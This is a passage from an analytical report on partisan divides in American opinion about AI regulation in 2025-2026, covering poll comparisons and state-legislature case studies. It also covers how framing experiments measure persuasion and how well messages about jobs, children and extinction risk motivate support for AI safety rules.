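The parties' equal concern in June 2025 looks like a point at which Democrats were overtaking Republicans, rather than a lasting agreement. McClain and Park broke down Pew's 2026 answers by age, not party, but other polls from that year suggest that Democrats had become more concerned than Republicans. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In October, the progressive polling project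 Navigator Research asked whether people were more anxious or more hopeful about AI, and 46% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans chose anxious (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Neither result can extend Pew's series, because the polls asked different questions, and a person can think AI is moving too fast without being especially anxious about it.

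### The same question asked twice

Pew did repeat two other questions with party breakdowns. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, reported the shares with little or no confidence in the government and in companies:

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats minus Republicans (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
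| | 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| | 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 |

The change in answers about government is easy to explain. Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026, and people tend to trust a government run by their own party. The change in answers about companies is a more worrying sign that AI is becoming a party issue, because that question doesn't mention the government, and in 2024 both parties gave almost the same answer. Democrats may have come to associate the AI industry with Trump, although Pew's figures can't show why they changed their minds.

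In December 2025, Navigator Research found that 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI. By October 2026, support had risen to 74% among Democrats and 61% among Republicans, widening the gap from 4 points to 13. Over the same period, the share of Americans who named AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress tripled, from 7% to 21%. Attention and the partisan gap therefore grew together, as they did during the Kyoto debate on climate change. But two polls are weak evidence of a trend. If each poll had 400 respondents from each party, chance alone would change the gap by nine points or more about 6% of the time.

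The gap between the parties can narrow as attention to AI grows. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republican officials and from 75% to 84% among Democratic ones, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, however. Officials of the two parties also disagreed less about what AI would do than about what government should do about it.

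A party gap has begun to appear over jobs as well. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found no detectable party difference in perceived risk of job displacement through 2025, then a gap of 4.2 points in early 2026. They attribute most party differences in the use of AI to people's skills and occupations, but these don't explain the new gap in beliefs. An Axios-Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026) found a larger difference on another question about work, with 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expecting AI to hurt their career opportunities and wages.

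### Is regulation "not a partisan issue"?

In a survey conducted in February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Shawn Patterson Jr., a research analyst, concluded in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* that "the demand for regulation is not a partisan issue."

This view had a majority in both parties, as Patterson says, but the partisan gap was large, at 24 points, and the Republican majority was slim. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 519 Republicans, so the margin of error for that group is at least four points, and the true share of Republicans who hold this view could be just under half.

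The wording probably made the gap look bigger than it was. People asked whether the government has done "too little" are partly being asked to judge the government, and Republicans controlled the White House and Congress at the time. A Republican could want stricter rules and still hesitate to say that Trump had failed to provide them. Two months earlier, Navigator asked whether there should be more regulation and found a gap of only four points. The difference between the two polls may also reflect their samples, but Navigator's wording is a better measure of how many Republicans would accept new AI rules.

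Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 presidential election, would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight; the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. In each party, 22% thought she would have done about the same on AI, roughly twice the share who said so about the economy. By this measure, AI is less polarized than the other seven issues, but most people still choose their own party's candidate when a question names both.

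### What the parties share and what divides them

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The shares were similar in both parties. Only about half of adults gave promoting innovation such high priority, and the parties agreed on that too. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with countries like China, while Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

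Hardly anyone argues against human control of AI, but a senator could support that goal and still vote against every bill meant to achieve it. Republicans and Democrats also agree on some specific proposals. In surveys of 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* found large majorities of both parties in favor of a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI, and of tests for AI programs that make critical decisions.

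The gap varies widely from question to question. The table also includes a May poll in which Fox News asked voters whether protecting the public interest should come first. *Trump and AI*, a mid-September online poll of 1,007 likely voters that is also in the table, asked whether they put safety or innovation first.

| Opinion in 2026 | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
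| AI will be good for medical research | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 56% | 59% | −3 |
| Protecting the public interest comes first | Fox News | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| There should be more regulation | Navigator Research | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| AI will be bad for household utility costs | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 45% | 29% | 16 |
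| Worried about losing work to AI (employed people) | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 50% | 32% | 18 |
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77% | 53% | 24 |

The parties are closest on general values. They are further apart on how much harm AI is doing and on how well the government has responded.

Democrats and Republicans also disagree about who should make the rules. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. In March 2025, Pew Research Center found that 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively and 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the European Union and 54% trusted the United States. An international agreement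 to reduce catastrophic risk would therefore face a partisan divide that a domestic testing rule might not.

Evidence on China is less consistent. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which Trump's voters were especially likely to put a high priority on staying ahead of other countries. But when Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in March to choose the bigger risk, 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats picked lightly regulated AI companies over strict rules that might let China take the lead. The six-point difference could be chance, but the responses suggest that many Republicans can care about the rivalry with China without seeing it as a reason to leave AI companies alone.

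### Which party people trust on AI

Polls differ on whether either party has an advantage on AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* describes a "significant advantage" for Democrats among likely voters in mid-September 2026. About a week later, AP-NORC found the parties almost level among all adults. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reports a two-point Republican lead in a New York Times and Siena poll. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) shows Republicans 13 points behind. Fox News found a narrow Democratic lead in April.

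| Poll in 2026 | Democrats better | Republicans better | Did not pick a party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, September | 23% | 21% | 56% |

Some of the disagreement between polls comes from the answers they offer. A poll that makes it hard to avoid choosing a party will record a preference for many people who don't really have one. AP-NORC let people say they trusted neither party to do a good job, and 39% did. In an NBC News poll that The Washington Times reported in March, 33% of voters thought both parties were bad on AI and 24% saw little difference between them.

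But a "neither" option can't fully explain the difference between the polls. If it drew equally from both parties' supporters, it would shrink Quinnipiac's 13-point Democratic lead to about eight points, not two. The Quinnipiac sample wasn't unusually Democratic either. On the economy, Democrats led by six points in that poll and by seven in the Times/Siena poll, and their leads on immigration and the cost of living differed between the polls by only four or five points. On AI the results were 15 points apart. One would expect such a gap if many voters hadn't thought about the question before they were asked.

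However, the parties' standing on AI already varies widely by age. In the Times/Siena poll, Republicans trailed on the issue by 32 points among voters under 30 and led by 15 among those aged 45 to 64. Concern has also grown fastest among young adults. If they come to see AI as a reason to vote for Democrats, the issue could become more partisan even if nobody over 45 changes their mind.

### Four triggers in state legislatures

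Polls show that the gap is growing, but not why a particular AI bill becomes partisan. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied this question in state legislatures before ChatGPT was released. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got survey answers from 129 in 44 states. They also examined debates and votes on four AI measures that became law between 2019 and 2022. They identified four "partisan triggers" that can divide the parties on a new issue.

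Whether AI divides the parties can depend on how people define the problem. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that helps courts decide which defendants to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias, and supporters warned about racial discrimination. Opponents denied that such bias existed or called it theoretical. The Republican sponsor then shifted the argument to transparency, because nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. An amended bill, which no longer required proof of fairness, passed unanimously. The parties had long argued about bias but had no position on the new problem of secret software.

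**Policy tools.** Illinois passed a bipartisan law in 2019 that made employers notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, but a small group of Republicans voted against it, calling it a burden on business. Legislators in the survey also divided by party, with 67% of Democrats preferring formal government regulation of AI to looser oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans.

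When Colorado debated AI in insurance pricing in 2021, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the bill or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. It passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics testified for a bill restricting facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed it. Some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill supported this one. Business doesn't always push Republicans against regulation. In Idaho, a trade group for bail insurers helped draft a bill to regulate software that threatened its members' business.

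How far an AI bill divides the parties can depend on the policy area it is attached to. Among Democratic legislators, 51% thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. On self-driving vehicles, the parties hardly differed (28% and 31%). Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which made it less like an ordinary fight over policing. Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic "subsystem shopping," meaning that advocates look for the policy area where their proposal will meet the least resistance.

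The cases make the triggers plausible, but their effects can't be separated. Colorado's insurance bill combined racial discrimination, regulation of private business and a united industry, any of which might have been enough to produce a party-line vote. All four measures became law, so the cases leave out bills that partisanship killed. The survey's findings of agreement are also weaker than they look. It included about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap between the parties of less than about 17 percentage points would often not be statistically significant. Only 2% of the legislators contacted responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

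Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement on mild rules can be a "pseudo-consensus." A Democrat may vote for a notification requirement as a first step toward stricter rules, while a Republican may vote for it hoping to prevent them. They discover that they disagree when someone proposes the next bill. National majorities for "more regulation" could also be a pseudo-consensus.

### Beliefs about who wins and who loses

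A conflict over jobs could divide the parties even if they agreed about safety testing. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (*Public Opinion Quarterly*, 2026), Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues analyzed a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians. They asked respondents what they expected AI to do to prices, product quality, wages and hiring, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They then used a statistical method called latent class analysis to group people by the pattern of their answers.

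*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) sorts people into four groups: complementers, who expect AI to make workers more capable; substituters, who expect it to replace them; skeptics, who doubt that the predicted effects will happen; and uncertains, who don't know. People who saw AI as a threat favored policies to delay job losses over policies to help workers adapt. Substituters were more likely to support heavy AI regulation, taxes on automation and restrictions on immigration.

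Borwein and colleagues concluded that these beliefs already polarized voters along party lines and that politicians could easily exploit them. But substituters support both taxes on automation, which would normally appeal more to Democrats, and restrictions on immigration, which would normally appeal more to Republicans. Either party could therefore compete for people who fear that AI will replace them.

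The survey dates from November 2023, before Democrats' concern about AI had caught up with Republicans'. Respondents answered only once, so the survey can't show whether beliefs about AI affected their votes or whether they adopted beliefs that suited their party. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, also points out that experience with AI could change these views. The result seems to conflict with that of Bloom and Makridis, who found no party gap in perceived job risk through 2025. The findings most likely differ because the studies measured different beliefs, since someone can believe that AI will hurt workers and consumers in general without expecting to be replaced. Magistro and two of her coauthors have begun a two-year project to track these beliefs, which could help answer these questions.

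People in different parties can still agree on jobs policy. In an experiment described by Northeastern Global News, Magistro and her colleagues gave 6,000 Americans and Canadians scenarios in which AI or offshoring affected workers. Retraining was the most popular response to AI-related job losses and had support across party lines.

### Mixed signals from party leaders

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote exaggerates how much the parties agreed. House Republicans had passed the bill with the moratorium in it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, moved to strike it after a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, failed. Cruz then voted to remove it too. Many senators voted for removal because the moratorium was already going to fail, so the vote doesn't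 show that 99 of them wanted states to regulate AI.

The fight over preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law, soon resumed. Supporters failed to get a similar provision into a defense bill in late 2025, and that December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Some of the strongest opposition to preemption came from other Republicans, including Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas.

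Election spending by AI interests does not divide clearly by party either. Leading the Future, a political committee, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes strict state rules and supports candidates from both parties. Two former congressmen, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, founded a rival network, Public First, which supports candidates who favor safeguards. Because both networks spend money in both parties, their advertising gives voters little reason to associate either position with one party.

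In September 2026, when leaders of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown, Trump argued that slowing would give China an advantage, and he attacked the "doomers" online. His vice president, JD Vance, told an international summit in Paris in 2025 that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Rothschild describes other Republicans as more nuanced than Trump, and Democrats as "all over the map," treating the issue as urgent but without a shared plan.

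Republican voters had not simply adopted Trump's view of AI. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure about it. While 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, only 28% thought Trump did. The poll took place on September 15 and 16, in the week of his attacks on the doomers, so the attacks had had little time to influence anyone. It also used online panels, which may not represent Republicans well, but the gap between his two approval ratings is too wide to be sampling error.

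The parties may also face different pressure from their voters. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, argues that if people come to see AI as mainly a threat to professional jobs in Democratic cities, Democrats will have anxious constituents demanding action, while Republicans can dismiss the losses as other people's problem. A larger share of Democrats than Republicans worry about their jobs, which fits this argument. But truck drivers and warehouse workers can also lose jobs to automation, and many of them vote Republican. Leicht's prediction depends on which jobs are lost first, or at least on which losses get the most news coverage.

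### How AI compares with climate change

The partisan gap on AI is still much smaller than the gap on climate change. In 2026, Democrats and Republicans were 56 points apart on whether the federal government should do more about climate change, compared with 13 to 24 points on AI regulation. The AI gap looks more like the climate gap around 2001, when the parties were 11 points apart on whether global warming had begun.

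As in the early years of the climate split, most of the recent growth in the gap on AI regulation has come from Democrats. Republicans could still shift later, as they did on climate, when their belief in global warming fell sharply after holding fairly steady for years.

A lopsided Senate vote also does little to keep an issue from becoming partisan. The Senate voted unanimously on climate treaties in July 1997, only months before the Kyoto campaign began to divide the parties' strongest supporters. Trump's campaign against an AI slowdown could have a similar effect with the parties reversed. Merkley and Stecula found that Republicans reacted against Democratic leaders on climate change. Democrats may be reacting against Trump in the same way, which would explain why their opinions have moved more than those of his supporters.

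AI and climate change differ most in how party leaders treat them. By 2010 a Republican candidate could hardly accept mainstream climate science, whereas Republican governors and senators could still oppose Trump on state AI laws. The AI industry is also less united than the fossil fuel industry was, since AI companies fund both sides and some of their leaders have asked for slower development.

Solution aversion could also work against AI rules, since Republican state legislators were already wary of formal regulation in 2021. If Congress debates a law with large and visible costs, support among Republicans may fall even if they still think the danger is real.

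### Other countries

AI has not become strongly polarizing in other advanced democracies either, according to *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism. In Latin America, however, education and political orientation are the best predictors of fear of losing a job to AI, according to *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), which uses surveys from 2017 to 2023. In Canada, the division between local politicians and their constituents may matter as much as party. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians with 5,510 of their constituents and finds systematically different beliefs about what AI will do to companies, consumers and workers. Where several parties compete, a government may also need partners to pass a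 law, so one party's hostility to AI rules would not necessarily split the country in two.

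## How framing experiments work and how long their effects last

Polls can show how many people in each party support a rule for AI, but not which arguments would change that number. Comparing people who have heard an argument with people who haven't doesn't help much, because someone who reads a long article about AI safety was probably already interested. A framing experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to see different messages.

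### From random assignment to a difference in means

Suppose researchers want to know whether an appeal to protecting children raises support for a rule that makes companies test AI systems before release. They recruit 1,000 adults and randomly assign half to a treatment group and half to a control group. The treatment group reads a short text about how the rule would protect children, while the control group reads nothing or something unrelated. Everyone answers the same question about the rule afterward. Random assignment makes the groups alike in age, party and everything else, apart from chance differences. If their answers differ by more than chance can explain, the text must be the cause.

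Say that 60% of the treatment group and 54% of the control group support the rule. The effect is the difference between the two means, 6 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance from one such experiment to the next, is

√(0.60 × 0.40/500 + 0.54 × 0.46/500) ≈ 0.031

or about 3.1 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from −0.1 to 12.1 points. So even with 1,000 people, the researchers can't quite rule out that the text did nothing, and it may also have been twice as effective as it looks.

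Many experiments compare a favorable text with an unfavorable one and have no neutral control group. If the favorable text raises support by 6 points and the unfavorable one lowers it by 6, the reported framing effect is 12 points, although each text moved opinion by only 6.

The appeal to children is an *emphasis frame*, which stresses one consideration among several. Emphasis frames often contain new information too. For example, a reader may not have known that chatbots had harmed any children. In experiments for her doctoral thesis, *Framing politics*, Lecheler (2010) found that news frames worked more by changing what people believed about an issue than by changing how much weight they gave each belief.

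An *equivalency frame* describes the same facts in different words. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that one program would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. When told that 400 people would die under the same program, 22% chose it. Advocates can rarely use equivalency frames. "Protects children" and "limits corporate power" are different arguments for a rule, so the research on emphasis frames is more relevant to AI policy.

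### Why differences between parties are hard to detect

An advocate who wants support from both parties also needs to know how the message affects each one. Suppose both groups in the invented experiment are half Democratic and half Republican:

| | Control group | Treatment group | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 54 + 6 = 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Republicans | 54 − 6 = 48% | 50% | 2 points |
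| Everyone | 54% | 60% | 6 points |

The appeal's estimated effect is five times as large among Democrats as among Republicans, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the parties differ. Each party's effect comes from comparing 250 people with 250 others, which raises its standard error to about 4.4 points. The difference between the two effects includes the uncertainty of both, so its standard error is about 6.2 points, twice that of the overall effect. The interval for the 8-point difference runs from about −4 to 20, so the appeal may work equally well in both parties, or even slightly better among Republicans. For Republicans alone, anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 11 fits the data.

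*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), by the statistician Andrew Gelman, considers a study with an 80% chance of detecting its main effect, where the difference in effect between two equal-sized subgroups is half as large as the main effect. The study has only about an 11% chance of detecting that difference. The difference is half the size of the main effect and has twice the standard error, so detecting it with 80% probability requires cutting its standard error to a quarter, which takes 16 times as many people. For example, detecting a 6-point overall effect with 80% probability takes about 2,100 people, while detecting a 3-point difference in effect between the parties takes about 34,000.

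Few message tests are anywhere near that size, so most would find "no significant difference by party" whether the frame was bipartisan or mildly divisive. The few that did find a difference would exaggerate it. In Gelman's example, an estimate has to be at least about 2.8 times the true value to count as significant. Measuring opinions both before and after the message makes all the estimates more precise, but the difference between parties still has twice the standard error of the overall effect.

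### How quickly effects fade

Most experiments measure opinion minutes after the message. To find out how long an effect lasts, researchers have to question the same people again later. Lecheler and de Vreese (2011), in *Getting real*, did so with 625 participants after one day, one week and two weeks, and found the effects "surprisingly persistent." The effects lasted longest among people who knew a moderate amount about politics. One explanation is that people who know little are easy to influence but soon forget the argument, while people who know a lot remember it but know many other arguments to weigh against it.

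Effects faded faster in later experiments. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock 2021) reports that an opinion article or video typically changes support for a policy by about five percentage points, and that a third to a half of the effect remains after ten days. Coppock questioned people again after 30 days in only one study, which used newspaper opinion articles. The effect had shrunk by day 10 but was no smaller by day 30. This resembles the curve for collective memory, which drops steeply and then declines slowly, but one study can't establish a general pattern.

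At that rate, a 6-point effect would be 2 or 3 points after ten days. Effects that small might matter in a close vote, but they are hard to measure. An experiment needs about 12,000 people to return for the second survey to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-point effect. A group that tests a message on 1,000 people and finds no effect ten days later has learned little about whether the effect lasted.

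In *The duration of news framing effects*, Lecheler and de Vreese concluded from earlier studies that negative frames tend to have longer-lasting effects than positive ones. They also noted that effects seem to last longer on issues with little news coverage, probably because people hear less about those issues between surveys. In Lecheler's thesis, frames had no effect on opinions about a prominent welfare issue but rather large effects on opinions about a less important trade issue.

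Very few people name AI as the country's most important problem, so messages about it may work well in surveys now but lose much of their effect if AI becomes a major campaign issue.

### Repeated and competing frames

A campaign normally repeats its message, so a single exposure may be a poor guide to what it can achieve. Lecheler, Keer and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of repetitive news framing on political opinions over time*, gave 296 Dutch adults articles for or against spending more on care for the elderly. Some people read one article. Others read four with the same slant over two weeks. The table shows how far apart readers of the favorable and unfavorable articles were, in points on a seven-point scale:

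| | One article | Four articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right after the first article | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| After two weeks | 0.13 | 1.12 |
| After six weeks | −0.05 | 0.48 |

The effect of 1.12 was measured just after participants had read their fourth article. The effect of 0.48 is more impressive because it was measured four weeks after the last article. But with about 60 people in each group, the difference between the two six-week results (0.53) has an interval from roughly zero to 1.1. Repetition probably made the effect last longer, but the experiment was too small to show by how much.

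After six weeks, the remaining effect in Lecheler and colleagues' study was similar for people with low (0.45), moderate (0.47) and high (0.48) knowledge. Only the middle estimate was precise enough to be statistically significant. The researchers also concluded that only moderately knowledgeable people were still affected, but their estimates don't support this, and the three groups may not have differed at all.

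Repetition strengthened the negative frame but had no significant effect on the positive one. That could equally help people who warn about the dangers of AI and people who warn about the cost of regulating it. But Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2010) thought repetition played only a minor role and mattered only for strong frames, and some advertising research has found that people begin to resist a message after about three repetitions.

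Chong and Druckman were mainly interested in competition between frames. In one of their experiments, people read arguments about the Patriot Act, the antiterrorism law Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. When people got opposing messages together, the messages tended to cancel each other out. Others got the messages days apart, and most of them gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought the issue through as they read were an exception, and their opinions were more stable.

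In Lecheler's follow-up experiment, the most recent frame also had the most influence, though in one scenario only when more than a week separated the frames. In a debate over an AI testing rule, a September appeal about children could lose most of its effect after a late-October advertisement about falling behind China. A test with no opposing message therefore measures a frame's effect under the best conditions.

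The first message people see can also have an advantage, at least when they choose what to read. Druckman, Jordan Fein and Thomas Leeper (2012) ran four sessions over three weeks and let some participants pick their own articles. Those who had already seen one frame tended to look for more articles that used it, and they found later opposing frames less persuasive. Whether the first or last message has more influence probably depends on how actively people follow the issue. Most people don't look for articles about AI policy, so the last message may well influence them more.

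### What an experiment leaves out

Survey participants have to look at the message, while in ordinary life most people would scroll past it. If a text raises support by 6 points among its readers but only one voter in ten reads it, support among all voters rises by 0.6 points. For this reason, field experiments, which test messages in everyday settings, probably produce smaller effects than survey experiments, as John Sides noted in Coppock, Mutz and colleagues' *Conversation Among Critics* (2023).

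Prior exposure can make an argument look weaker than it is. Suppose half the participants in both the treatment and control groups heard the appeal to children on the news last week, and it has already had its full effect on them. Reading it again changes nothing for them, so a text that would move a new audience by 6 points would show an effect of only 3. That is a fair estimate of what another advertisement would achieve, but it understates the argument's total effect.

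Diana Mutz, another political scientist in that conversation, complained that most survey experiments never check whether people believed the information they read. If a warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks has no effect, people may have doubted it, or they may have believed it and still opposed the rule. An advocate would offer better evidence in the first case and a different argument in the second.

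Supporting a rule in a survey also takes little effort and no money. Lecheler and de Vreese found that researchers had measured how frames affect voting intentions over time, but had hardly studied what people do. The climate experiment in 63 countries included a real task, but none of its interventions got people to do more of it. Someone who agrees that companies should test AI systems may not call a senator about it, let alone pay more for a product.

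### Dial ratings and best-to-worst rankings

Campaigns often choose their messages by other methods. In a dial session, a group of people watch a speech or advertisement and turn a dial up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. The organizers plot each party's average second by second, so they can see which phrase made Republicans turn the dial down. Focus groups usually discuss the material afterward, which helps reveal phrases they misunderstand. But everyone sees the same message, so there is no control group, and a few dozen people are too few to represent the country.

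In a best-to-worst ranking, respondents see a few messages at a time and pick the most and least convincing. If a message appears 400 times and people choose it as best 180 times and worst 60 times, its score is (180 − 60)/400, or 0.30. This method is an inexpensive way to compare dozens of messages. However, the scores are only relative, so a message can rank first even if none of the messages changes anyone's mind.

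Both methods measure what people think of a message, not how it changes their opinion of the policy. Coppock argues that researchers have often confused the two. People dislike arguments against their own position and rate them poorly, but in his experiments those arguments still persuaded them slightly. A campaign that cuts every message Republicans dislike could therefore cut some that persuade them. Dials and rankings are useful for narrowing a long list of messages, but finding out whether those messages persuade people requires an experiment.

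### Parties that move in parallel

Coppock's main finding is that Democrats and Republicans usually shift their views in the same direction, and by similar amounts, when they receive the same information. He calls this persuasion in parallel. His book draws on 23 survey experiments; a single one is usually too small to compare the parties well.

Similar effects can still differ in ways that could matter politically. In one experiment, people recruited online read an article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator, in favor of a flat income tax. On a seven-point scale, support rose by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Coppock considers the two movements parallel and the difference between them mild. But the parties had started a little over one point apart, and the article widened that gap by more than half a point. Among policy professionals who read the same article, the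 effects were 0.52 points for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats, too close to tell apart.

Parallel persuasion would make it easier to build majorities in both parties, but it wouldn't bring the parties closer together. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans support an AI testing rule, and a message adds 5 points in each party. Republican support rises to a safer majority of 65%, but the gap stays at 20 points. If the message appears only on channels that Democrats watch, the gap grows to 25 points, even though Republicans would have responded just as much. Andrew Little, another of Coppock's critics, made the same point about unequal exposure. Unequal exposure could help explain how the parties moved apart on climate change while people in experiments moved in the same direction.

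Coppock also excludes party cues from his theory. News that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually raises support among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats, so it pushes the parties apart. Sides doubted that experiments without such cues reveal much about real politics, where most messages contain them. Druckman replied that the content of a message can still matter when people know where the parties stand.

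Hostility between the parties may also limit framing effects. In two survey experiments by the communication researcher Jin Woo Kim, partisans accepted information that favored the other side under ordinary conditions. When he made a randomly chosen group feel adversarial, they dismissed more of it, and the two sides disagreed more after considering the same information.

Sides thought the best evidence for parallel persuasion outside experiments was that support for gay rights and marijuana legalization rose in both parties over many years. Even these gains may not last, since he believed party cues were already reducing Republicans' acceptance of gay relationships.

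## Which messages raise support for AI safety rules

Two tests have compared how well messages about different AI risks motivate people to act, and messages about extinction did worst in both. In other experiments, warnings of catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. There is less evidence on support for rules, because most researchers measured something else. In a 2021 test, for example, James Bingaman and colleagues examined how texts and pictures affected support for AI itself. A message can raise concern without raising support for a law if people doubt that the law would help.

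### Jobs and children against extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans on which messages about AI would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk. The team wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four and picked the best and worst in each.

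Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and messages about existential risk scored lowest.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance probably had little effect on the order of the themes. The choice of messages mattered more. One of the three mental health messages described AI as a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. That message scored so badly that it lowered the theme's average, which was zero without it. Three different messages about extinction might also have done better. Scores varied least among the messages about children, so that theme's result probably depends less on the wording.

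The ranking can't show whether any of the messages would make people act, because respondents only predicted their own behavior. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about jobs may therefore lead to less pressure on Congress than their high score suggests.

Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk was the worst theme in all demographic groups, but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. These young adults belong to the age group in which concern about AI has risen fastest. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so a national ranking can hide differences between the parties.

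Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why messages about extinction fail. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of these mechanisms for AI, and their ranking of messages counts against the first one. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they scored higher than messages about existential risk, possibly because of worries about global security, as the researchers suggest. The lack of personal reference points fits the ranking better, since most people can picture a bomb or a layoff more easily than a machine taking over. If that is the main obstacle, a concrete example might make the risk of extinction easier to take seriously.

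### A British trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, tested messages on 3,467 British adults in March 2026. It randomly assigned people to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, gives the scores on the Lab's index:

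| Harm | Willingness to act (index) |
| --- | --- |
| Environment | 100 |
| Jobs | 58 |
| Relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The environment's top score of exactly 100 suggests that the Lab scaled the index to the most motivating harm. If so, extinction's score means that it rated about a seventh as high as the environment, not that 14% of people were willing to act.

More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. A signature is better evidence of support than a stated intention, but the total doesn't show which texts persuaded people to sign. In its Manifund funding request, *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*, the Lab planned eight groups. If it kept to that plan, each group had about 430 people, and the signing rates of two groups would have to differ by about six percentage points before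 chance became an unlikely explanation.

The British and American tests don't show which theme works best, because the American one had no environmental messages and the British one didn't cover children's relationships with AI companions. But in both tests, messages about jobs motivated people far more than messages about extinction, even though the tests used different methods.

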